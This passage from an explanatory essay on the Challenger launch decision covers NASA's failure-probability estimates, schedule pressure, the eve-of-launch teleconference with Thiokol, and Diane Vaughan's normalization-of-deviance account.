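| Figures NASA had the contractor assume | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Air Force review | Past launches | About 1 in 100 |
| Nuclear safety panel | Analysis of 1,903 past launches | 1 in 1,000 |
| Johnson Space Center | Engineering judgment | 1 in 100,000 |

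The panel seems to have given the shuttle much credit for improving on older rockets. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about two failures in 1,903 launches, compared with 19 at the Air Force's rate and 48 at the contractor's. NASA was therefore rejecting an estimate that already allowed generously for better design.

At the same hearing, Silveira said that NASA had used engineering judgment to reach a "design objective" of one failure in 100,000 uses, and that it had built the boosters to that level. This is the clearest statement that the number was a target. A very demanding target may be good for safety, but it is not evidence that the hardware meets it. NASA's chief engineer did not distinguish the target from the actual risk. Jones quotes the chief engineer as saying, even after the accident, that the actual risk "would be 10 to the minus 5", or 1 in 100,000, again based on engineering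 judgment. A retired NASA official gave Jones's source a plausible explanation for this confusion. The official said that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed risk by what they thought acceptable, without checking it.

Managers also applied the figure beyond the boosters. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the early studies that used the experts' opinions put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at one in several thousand flights. Yet managers gave Feynman 1 in 100,000 for the whole shuttle, a much lower risk than these studies had found even with NASA's preferred inputs. Officials often casually quoted figures of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, sometimes for a subsystem and sometimes for an entire mission. By then they seem to have used the number to express confidence, whatever it was supposed to describe.

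### When an accident counts as credible

A low estimate can remove an accident from a safety analysis. The environmental impact statement for Galileo, which eventually flew in 1989, included a "maximum credible case", the accidental release that would do the most harm to people's health. The analysts treated anything less likely than 1 in 10 million as too improbable to consider.

The chance of a release is the chance of losing the shuttle multiplied by the chance that such a loss releases plutonium. Suppose the second chance is 1 in 1,000. This number is invented for illustration and does not come from any of the safety studies. With management's loss probability, the calculation is:

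1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million

That is ten times below the limit, so the analysts could leave the release out. With the engineers' loss probability, it becomes:

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

The release is now a hundred times the limit. The analysts would have to work out how far the plutonium might spread and how many people it might harm, although the spacecraft, its fuel container and the weather are the same. In this example, the release reaches the limit at a loss probability of 1 in 10,000. Even the nuclear safety panel's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a booster failure would put the release above the limit if such a failure meant losing the shuttle.

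The limit comes from a later analysis, so it is not evidence that anyone at NASA chose 1 in 100,000 to get below it. But it shows why an unsupported opinion about boosters could matter so much. Once the estimated probability of a release falls below the limit, nobody has to study the release's consequences, and nothing in the analysis will prompt a second look.

### Thin data and borrowed failure rates

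The best argument for NASA's position is that it had very little relevant data. The shuttle had flown only 24 times, and Silveira complained that calculations based on older rockets did not account for advances in design or the extra safety margins in crewed rockets. A lack of statistical data still hampered NASA when it began to experiment with probabilistic methods after the accident, according to Bell and Esch (1989) in *The Space Shuttle*. An engineer who remembered Apollo could reasonably fear that an estimate based on poor data would be wrong, yet look precise and frighten Congress.

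The failure record of older rockets can still be a starting point for an estimate. The National Research Council put the long-run rate of catastrophic failure for solid rocket motors of mature design at 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for a pair, and suggested that analysts ask how the shuttle differed. The shuttle's field joint resembled the one on the Titan III, an earlier American rocket. Analysts could expect fewer failures because the shuttle joint had a second O-ring, but more because of how its insulation was arranged. Silveira's objection included only the differences that made the shuttle look safer.

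Paté-Cornell and Dillon argue that risk assessment is most useful when a system has hardly flown, because analysts can break it into components that have longer records. NASA had test results and engineering analyses of this kind. The National Research Council found that the agency's staff often used them, but only to reach judgments that contained no numbers.

Refusing to give any number would have been consistent, and Lovingood did so at first when he told Feynman that he could not quantify the reliability of the engines. But NASA rejected 1 in 40 because the evidence was unsuitable, then put forward 1 in 100,000 with far less evidence. Very low probabilities are much harder to establish than high ones. To show from flights alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below 1 in 100, NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss, compared with about 300,000 to show that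 it is below 1 in 100,000.

Bad experience with Apollo can explain why NASA's officials distrusted high estimates of risk, but it did not justify their confidence in a low one. It also makes deliberate deception a less likely explanation in at least some cases. Silveira defended the 1 in 100,000 figure to Congress five weeks after a booster had destroyed a shuttle, when it could only embarrass NASA. An official who privately thought the risk was 1 in 100 would have had good reason to stop defending the lower figure by then.

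## The Rogers Commission and Congress: schedule, cost and blocked warnings

Distrust of calculated odds may explain why NASA's managers believed a low figure, but it doesn't explain why Challenger flew when the contractor's engineers opposed the launch. The official explanation is that NASA was under pressure to fly often and cheaply, and that the engineers' warning never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. In February 1986, after three days of testimony, William Rogers called the launch procedure "clearly flawed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. His commission reported in June. In October the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) accepted most of the commission's findings but disagreed about where the main fault lay.

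### A contract won on price

In 1973, four companies bid to build the booster motors. NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last for design, development and verification, second for manufacturing and first for management. Its overall score tied for second, but it offered the lowest cost in both development and production, and the selection officials gave cost the most weight. They thought Thiokol could easily correct the technical weaknesses in its proposal without losing its price advantage. The contract was worth an estimated $800 million.

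The choice of Thiokol shows how much NASA cared about cost, but not that a more expensive bidder would have built a safer joint. The Rogers Commission reported that the selection officials singled out Thiokol's double O-ring for praise because it seemed more reliable and made leak checks cheaper. After winning the contract, Thiokol changed the arrangement of the two rings, with NASA's agreement, partly to make the motors easier to assemble.

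### The flight rate

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical. That required frequent flights, but the agency never came close to its targets. In July 1982 President Reagan made the shuttle the country's main launcher for military and civilian government missions. The Commission later wrote that this reliance had put "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more, in a passage that NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints.

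| Plan or record | Flights per year |
|---|---|
| Early plan | About 52 |
| NASA's 1985 projection for 1990 | 24 |
| Schedule for 1986 | 15 |
| Most that the two crew simulators could support | 12 to 15 |
| Flown in 1985 | 9 |

Even nine flights strained the program. NASA had put off buying spare parts to save money, so technicians took parts from other orbiters. Challenger needed about 300 parts before its last flight, and 45 of them came from other orbiters. Some employees at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to lift off.

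NASA was also reluctant to refuse its customers. When the owner of one communications satellite asked to delay its launch by three months, the cargo changed on four flights, including Challenger's last. NASA could have charged penalties for such requests but never did. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at Johnson, told the Rogers Commission that his staff had complained about late changes, but that political considerations outweighed their objections.

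The schedule directly affected safety when it left too little time to learn from one flight before the next. NASA held the top-level readiness review for Challenger's last flight while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors found an eroded O-ring in a field joint of that shuttle's boosters, but they did not finish their work until four days after the review. Schedule pressure also kept NASA from approving safety improvements for the first two Centaurs. The Centaur was a rocket stage that was to carry the Galileo probe onward from the shuttle in May 1986. After the accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million for those improvements.

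In the official account, the pressure on managers came from targets and commitments they had worked under for years. Rumors spread that someone outside NASA had ordered the launch, perhaps so the crew could speak to the President during the State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied under oath that there had been any outside pressure, and investigators found no plan for such a broadcast.

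Thiokol's commercial interest gave it some reason to fix the joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of its seal engineers, warned in a memo on 22 July 1985 that without a timely solution to the O-ring problem, NASA might give the work to a competitor or lose a flight. In a second memo, nine days later, he warned of "loss of human life". The company set up a task force in August but gave it little support. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the team "by every possible means".

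### The constraint that stayed at Marshall

The most serious O-ring damage before the accident was in a nozzle joint on flight 51-B in April 1985. When Thiokol took the joint apart in June, its engineers found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inch, although they had predicted 0.070 inch at most. The secondary ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inch, eight times the prediction. The Rogers Commission calculated that if a field joint exceeded its prediction by the same ratio, hot gas would erode 0.225 inch of a ring 0.280 inch thick.

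Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded by imposing the launch constraint, which he later waived six times. He told the Commission that to him a constraint meant addressing the problem at every readiness review and showing that the latest damage was within NASA's experience.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not also put a constraint on the field joint, since the prediction method had just failed. Mulloy replied that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start, and that putty had hidden the fault during a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch. The field joints were already checked at 200 pounds, which would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. But Mulloy acknowledged that the higher pressure also left holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the O-rings.

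NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, the program manager's office at Johnson, but Marshall did not. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the request but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, and that this was why nobody raised the constraint at the reviews for Challenger's last flight. The dates do not fit this explanation well, because a December entry recorded only that Thiokol had requested closure, and the entry that called the problem closed was dated 23 January, eight days after the top-level review.

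Other information became less alarming as it moved upward. In February 1985 Mulloy took an 18-page briefing on the flight 51-C damage to a review at Marshall. The briefing included a warning that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. For the Level I review at headquarters, Marshall cut the briefing to one page, described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. Marshall gave redundancy as one reason for accepting the risk, although the joint had officially lost its redundant rating more than two years earlier.

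In July 1985, Jesse Moore, who chaired the Level I reviews, heard about the failed nozzle seal. He believed that the higher test pressure had solved the problem. Nobody told him that the erosion had far exceeded the prediction, or that the higher pressure could make erosion more likely.

### The missing safety staff

A strong safety office might have brought these facts to Moore's attention, but safety staff were in a poor position to challenge anyone. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, whose organization developed the hardware. The chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce had shrunk while the flight rate rose, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less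 checking.

In 1983 Johnson's safety director proposed streamlining the system by dropping the requirement that project offices report flight safety problems to the program manager. The Rogers Commission found that none of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 had gone to Level II management. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realized that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and the Mission Management Team did not include one.

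### The evening of 27 January

High crosswinds forced NASA to call off a launch attempt shortly after noon on 27 January 1986, and managers rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about 11 hours. At 2 p.m. on the 27th, the Mission Management Team discussed how the cold might affect the launch pad's drains and fire-suppression system, but did not discuss the O-rings.

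By then Lawrence Wear, Marshall's manager for the motors, had asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the cold. The question reached Utah, where Ebeling called together the seal engineers, who strongly opposed launching. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who obtained a forecast of 26 °F at launch time. McDonald asked that Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, be involved because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

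In a first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, understood this as a recommendation to delay. Although he later gave Feynman the 1 in 100,000 figure for the shuttle's average risk, he told his superior, Stanley Reinartz, that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. He also suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Johnson. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to involve Aldrich.

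The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the O-rings and thicken the grease around them. He compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring moved too slowly, it might fail after joint rotation had left the secondary ring unable to seal. Someone asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past O-rings on a flight at 75 °F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on 51-C, the coldest flight, had left far more soot.

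Lund then presented Thiokol's conclusion that NASA should not launch until the O-rings were at 53 °F or warmer, the temperature calculated for 51-C. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

Marshall's managers objected. Mulloy argued that the new data did not change the rationale for flying the shuttle, which already assumed that only one ring could be relied on to seal. He also complained that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. By one account, he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until "next April". George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately.

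The caucus in Utah lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president there, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint, but stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from earlier flights, which did not persuade them either. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, made the final decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not.

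Meanwhile, McDonald was still arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida. He did not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40 °F, the lowest temperature at which the motor was supposedly qualified. Mulloy said the limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55 °F. McDonald called this asinine, because so much propellant would barely cool in several hours even at 100 below zero. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

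At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area. They did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was outside the chain of command for launches and told nobody else. Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said after the accident that he was sure he would have stopped the flight if he had known about the 53 °F limit.

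### Who had to prove what

Contractors normally came to a readiness review to show that their hardware was safe to fly. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not safe. Lund also told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and said the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He said he realized only days later that the roles had switched.

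The burden of proof mattered because the evidence was weak. Suppose an engineer thought the joint had a 1 in 5 chance of failing, which would be an appalling risk. The engineer still could not prove that the joint would fail, and a manager could not prove that it would hold. Under the usual rule, which required proof that a launch was safe, this uncertainty would keep the shuttle on the ground. When engineers instead had to prove that a launch was unsafe, the same uncertainty allowed it to fly. A decision can therefore change without anyone revising their estimate of the danger. Lund's testimony fits this explanation better than the idea that new evidence had reassured him, although Mason did recall hearing an argument in the caucus that had not come across clearly before, based on Thiokol tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had cut 0.125 inch out of it.

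NASA received another warning the next morning from Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell's engineers did not know where it would go when the engines lit. Their representative told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a reservation rather than a refusal and went ahead. Rockwell's vice president of engineering later said that NASA normally asked for proof of safety. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous but criticized NASA for apparently requiring proof of danger. The ice did not cause the accident, but the House Committee on Science and Technology found that it had traveled far enough to hit the shuttle, although NASA's analysts had predicted that it would not.

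### The managers' defense

Mulloy denied that anyone had ordered Thiokol to reconsider. He thought the engineers had proposed a rule with little evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint, and gas had leaked past O-rings in warm weather as well as cold. That night's comparison left out the flights with no damage, which made his objection look stronger than it was. Mulloy also cited two tests in which an O-ring at 30 °F had sealed quickly enough. When Ride questioned him, he conceded that the ring had been in a test device, not an actual joint.

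He believed he had followed the rules by keeping the matter at his own level. No launch criterion covered joint temperature, Thiokol had withdrawn its objection, and project managers settled many problems without telling Aldrich. Hardy said the discussion was much like other readiness discussions and that nobody had stopped anyone from speaking. He and Mulloy remembered that McDonald, just before the caucus, had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching.

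Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, because managers were used to dealing with people. He and Lund described the final discussion as calm and rational. The Rogers Commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management changed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". It had good evidence that Marshall's reaction influenced the decision, since Lund said Hardy's comment made him wonder what he had missed. But none of the four managers testified that they had been thinking about the contract, so the Commission inferred the commercial motive from the circumstances.

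The "next April" remark is weaker evidence of pressure on Thiokol than its fame suggests. Mulloy admitted that he might have used some of those words, but he knew of nobody outside Kennedy who had heard them. His explanation may be more revealing, because he treated the limit's effect on the schedule as a reason to doubt the engineering behind it. He said he had meant that a 53 °F limit might prevent any launch until April, and he had asked whether it was "truly logical" that the shuttle needed such warm weather.

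### Where the House committee disagreed

The House Committee on Science and Technology blamed the schedule more than the Commission did, and it held Congress and the White House partly responsible. It found that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It also found that NASA's contract incentives mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule targets and did little to promote safety. The committee was partly criticizing itself, because it had authorized the shuttle's funds and supported the policy of frequent, cheap flights.

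The committee agreed that Marshall should have passed on the temperature warning, and said Reinartz might have broken NASA's rules by not reporting the teleconference. But it thought the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors, not poor communication. Information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, but managers had failed to understand how serious the problem was and had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month program of repairs. The committee even thought that NASA's managers received too much information, with too little indication of what was important.

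The strongest evidence for the committee's view is a meeting at NASA headquarters on 19 August 1985. Thiokol and Marshall described every known case of O-ring erosion and presented the recommendations that Feynman later questioned, including the advice to keep flying. The Rogers Commission itself found that the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. NASA flew five more missions before Challenger's last launch.

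The Commission better explains why the launch went ahead that morning, because the 53 °F recommendation was new and never reached Aldrich or Moore. The committee better explains why NASA was still using the joint. Blocked warnings might account for a low estimate of risk at headquarters, but they cannot account for Mulloy's or Hardy's confidence, because both men had known about the erosion for years and had just spent two hours listening to the engineers' case against launching.

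## Vaughan's account: normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), tried to explain how competent people who had studied the O-ring damage for years still trusted the joint. She argued that managers and engineers had examined the damage together, flight after flight, and each time had followed the rules and concluded that it was acceptable. Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance and its result an "incremental descent into poor judgment". In her account, NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

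According to Astronomy magazine, the dominant theory before Vaughan's was groupthink, in which members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement. In Vaughan's account, the engineers openly wrote down their doubts, analyzed them and signed off on them.

### A search for misconduct

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she wanted to study an organization that broke rules to reach its goals, and the Rogers Commission seemed to have found one. She checked the three most controversial violations in its report against the rules and discovered, in the thirteenth month of her research, that the actions had complied with them. She started again, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward.

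Vaughan concluded that outsiders had misunderstood NASA's vocabulary. Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for booster reviews. She found them on the charts for other shuttle parts too, and then came across a 1981 NASA document titled "The Acceptable Risk Process". Because the shuttle was experimental, some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and before each launch they had to decide whether to accept it. "Acceptable risk" meant that they had completed this procedure. Similarly, commissioners took "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, but a NASA waiver was a signed exception that followed an extra review.

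Vaughan also thought the hearings had made engineers and managers look more divided than they were. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before the launch, but the Commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed launching. These seven had helped prepare the risk assessments that NASA relied on when it flew with damaged rings. They had also once started a two-month launch delay, which showed that they could hold up a flight when they thought a problem was serious enough.

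### The five-step cycle

Vaughan found the same sequence of decisions repeating from launch to launch:

1. Engineers find a signal of potential danger, such as an eroded O-ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the danger.
3. Engineers and managers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. NASA launches the shuttle.

The first acceptance is especially important because it sets a numerical standard. If the flight goes well, the standard becomes a precedent, and at the next review, reviewers compare new damage with it instead of with the original design. They can reason carefully every time and still end up accepting damage that departs far from the original design.

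Feynman had compared NASA's reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight encouraged the agency to lower its standards for the next. Vaughan objected that nobody thought they were playing roulette, since they had engineering analysis as well as a run of successes. Both can be right, because Feynman was criticizing the inference from past success, while Vaughan was describing why the people who made it found it convincing.

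### How the standard for the joint moved

The Rogers Commission had already noticed that NASA and Thiokol responded to seal damage by accepting more of it. The Commission's history of the seals mostly fits Vaughan's cycle, and NASA and Thiokol relaxed their expectations of the joint at least five times.

| Period | Old standard | Argument for changing it | New standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–80 | The joint closes under pressure | Test motors do not leak, and larger O-rings and thicker shims compensate for the gap | The joint may open if the rings still seal |
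| 1981–82 | Hot gas never touches an O-ring | Holes in the putty caused the erosion, and engineers can improve the putty | Isolated erosion is a putty problem |
| 1982–83 | A second O-ring backs up the first | The Titan III rocket flew safely with one ring per joint | One dependable ring is enough |
| 1984 | Erosion is an exception | Erosion should not exceed 0.090 inch, and a ring cut to 0.095 inch still seals | Erosion of up to 0.090 inch is acceptable on any flight |
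| 1985 | Gas may erode the primary ring but not pass it | The exposure is brief, and there is a second ring | Some blow-by is acceptable |

After the 1977 water test showed the joint opening, Leon Ray of Marshall wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He thought the best long-term remedy was to redesign the tang. He also drafted the 1978 and 1979 memos that John Miller signed. The first called shims, thin metal pieces that tighten the joint, "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks". In February 1979 Ray visited two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one told him the gap was larger than any in their experience and suggested considering a different type of seal.

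NASA fitted larger rings and thicker shims but did not redesign the tang. In 1980 a certification committee asked NASA to burst-test a motor case with one O-ring removed. Program officials replied that existing and planned tests were sufficient and that specialists had found the safety factors "adequate for the current design". By then, officials were judging the joint by whether it leaked rather than whether it behaved as designed.

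Vaughan accused the Commission of misreporting Ray's 1977 memo as a rejection of the whole design, when he had rejected only the option of leaving it unchanged. She also pointed out that Ray later joined a team that made improvements he had listed. But the Commission's chapter on the seals quotes the memo correctly, and the 1979 memo was harsher.

The second flight, in November 1981, had 0.053 inch of erosion, the worst found in a field joint on any recovered booster. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty, which could focus hot gas into a jet aimed at one point on the ring. The next seven flights seemed reassuring. NASA lost one flight's boosters at sea, but the field joints from the other six flights came back without erosion or blow-by. This episode fits the five steps less well because officials skipped the formal acknowledgment. Nobody reported the erosion at the top-level review for the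 next flight, and Marshall did not assign it a tracking number, which it did for other anomalies.

Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the case for flying with a single working O-ring as part of the change from Criticality 1R to 1 in December 1982. He cited the Titan III, leak tests, the water tests and successful motor firings. The Titan comparison was weaker than it looked, because the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas away from its one O-ring, while the shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them and were meant to take the full pressure.

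McIntosh also included test data suggesting that the secondary ring would stay in place after all. He later told investigators that he had been "hoping for 1R". Mulloy, Hardy and Lovingood also believed that the backup would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly, although neither the Critical Items List nor the March 1983 waiver included this qualification. L. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver for headquarters, said people in the program regarded the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had. Arnold Aldrich and another Johnson manager said that NASA approved the waiver so that the sixth flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied.

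The new rating should have made everyone more cautious, but Thiokol and Marshall staff still labeled the joint 1R in some documents long afterwards. Managers could justify the joint on paper by counting only one ring, while still feeling reassured by the second.

Erosion returned to the field joints on the tenth flight, in February 1984. It charred about an inch of a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.03 to 0.05 inch. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inch, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed at well above the pressure in a firing motor. In March, Marshall staff recorded that some erosion was possible on future flights but was "not a constraint to future launches". The top-level review then approved the next flight, explicitly accepting that gas might reach the rings.

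The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inch was less than 6 percent, and the 0.090 limit applied only if the primary ring sealed. If it did not, gas would keep flowing around the ring and burn away more rubber. The calculation therefore assumed that the ring would seal, when the worry was that it might not. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, complained that Thiokol had not supplied data to justify its confidence in a damaged ring, and that Ray disputed the company's figures for joint rotation. NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of the joints in April 1984. Thiokol proposed a work program in May, but NASA did not get a final answer until August 1985, after eight more flights.

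Meanwhile, NASA's own leak check, which blew holes in the putty, was probably making the damage more common. Technicians had found only one damaged field-joint ring in the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights had erosion or blow-by in a field joint. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then 88 percent as the pressure went up in two steps. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew about this effect but kept the stronger test, accepting some erosion as a consequence of checking for leaks.

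The cold flight of January 1985 produced a new kind of damage. Hot gas got past the primary rings of two field joints and, in one of them, heated the secondary ring. Boisjoly described a race in such joints between the ring sealing and the gas eroding it. For the next top-level review, Marshall described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", and cited the review of March 1984 as its authority. That review had dealt with erosion of rings that sealed, but officials now used it as a precedent for rings that had leaked, which is very close to what Vaughan describes.

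Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, later told Mulloy that nobody had originally expected erosion and that the criteria for flying had loosened as the damage grew. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the nozzle joint whose primary ring had failed in April 1985. He also claimed that the field joints had a wide margin, because a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, more than twice the worst erosion found there. Another questioner, Alton Keel, reminded him that NASA's reviewers had approved flights using the margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inch.

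### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan named three conditions that kept the cycle going. One was the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who dealt with the joint. With each decision they became more convinced that the joint was an acceptable risk, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why warning signs made so little impression:

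- Mixed signals: a flight with damage would precede one with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem.
- Weak signals: the damage seemed to come from unusual circumstances that were unlikely to recur, such as the record cold of January 1985.
- Routine signals: the damage occurred so often that it began to look like normal behavior for the machine.

This makes it hard to say what evidence would have alarmed the group. Rare damage looked like a fluke, and frequent damage looked normal.

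Vaughan called another condition the "culture of production". NASA had promised Congress an efficient shuttle with frequent flights, and engineers generally expect to work within budgets, deadlines and a chain of command, so compromises between safety, cost and schedule seemed like part of the job. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachutes failed would sink, which was expensive, while "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

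Under this version of production pressure, the schedule could influence decisions without anyone knowingly putting it ahead of lives. NASA did stop flying for problems it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The schedule mattered most when a problem was ambiguous, the shuttle seemed to be working despite it, and a thorough investigation would have meant a delay.

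Vaughan's remaining condition is structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. At the lowest tier of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers could argue all day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, engineers had two pages and ten minutes, and most of the uncertainty had disappeared. Senior officials and safety staff relied on the work group for their information, so they usually adopted its conclusions. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

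An organization cannot send every chart to its top managers, so some information will inevitably be lost, but the organization's structure does not determine which information that is. Vaughan's concept is therefore a better explanation for why Marshall's February 1985 briefing shrank to one page than for why Marshall left out the temperature warning.

### How an estimate can drift

Normalization of deviance allows an organization's view of a risk to become badly wrong without anyone lying. Suppose that at each review, reviewers accept damage up to 20 percent deeper than the previous limit. After six reviews the limit has almost tripled (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), although nobody approved an increase of more than 20 percent. Someone who compared the sixth limit with the original design would see the problem at once, but the procedure doesn't include that comparison.

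A failure estimate can also become wrong if nobody updates it when the evidence changes. Nobody raised the 1 in 100,000 estimate for the boosters as the reasons for confidence disappeared. Johnson Space Center repeated it in its safety study of February 1985, three weeks after hot gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints. If reviewers check only whether the latest flight was within past experience, they will usually find that it was and leave the old estimate in place.

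Engineers sometimes have good reason to relax a standard, because a new vehicle never behaves exactly as predicted and some early limits turn out to be too strict. Reviewers can guard against drift by returning to the original requirement each time and asking whether the new evidence would justify relaxing it that far in one step. Few people at NASA in 1977 would have approved a joint they expected to leak hot gas on some flights and to rely on a backup they could not verify.

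Vaughan's account explains less well why managers and engineers gave such different estimates. If they had reached their conclusions together, their figures should have been similar. The estimates may have differed partly because "acceptable risk" had no number attached, so an engineer who thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 could sign the same form as a manager who thought it was 1 in 100,000. Structural secrecy may have widened the gap, since less of the uncertainty was passed on as information moved upward. Neither point explains Mulloy's confidence, because he saw the detailed charts.

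### Responsibility and dissent

Allinson (1998) argued in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book, that the word "mistake" trivializes what happened and hides who was accountable. He noted that Vaughan herself wrote that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system" by cutting staff and testing. In his view, an organization that does this on purpose cannot call the consequences an accident of routine. He also objected that nobody had told the crew about the damaged O-rings, so they had no chance to refuse a risk that others had judged acceptable. This objection holds even if every manager believed the joint was safe.

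Vaughan answers that if the causes lie in the organization, replacing the managers will not prevent another accident, because their successors will face the same forces. That is a good reason to reform the organization, but it does not show that the managers were blameless. People can be responsible for how they act under pressure, including whether they pass on bad news. Allinson also attacked Vaughan for calling the disaster "inevitable". In *System Effects*, Vaughan takes the milder position that both shuttle accidents "might have been prevented" because the long build-up gave people more chances to intervene.

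Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is also too strong. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall broke one by not reporting its launch constraint to Johnson. Vaughan described a constraint as a call for extra review, not a ban on flying. But under Marshall's 1980 definition, a serious problem remained a constraint until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to conclude it would not happen on the next flight. In 1984, Marshall's staff declined to treat field-joint erosion as a constraint, even though they stated that it might recur. Mulloy waived the 1985 constraint if new damage was within past experience. The meaning of the rule seems to have changed along with the standard for the joint, which supports Vaughan's account of how standards slip but weakens her claim that people were following the rules.

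Dissent is another difficulty for Vaughan's account. Vaughan argued that Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 sounded more alarming to outsiders than to NASA, because "catastrophe" was an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which the official category does not explain. In the same memo, six months before the accident, he said that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been "to fly without fear of failure", a clear description of normalization by an insider. This suggests that Vaughan was right about the shared belief up to mid-1985, and that some engineers had then begun to abandon it.

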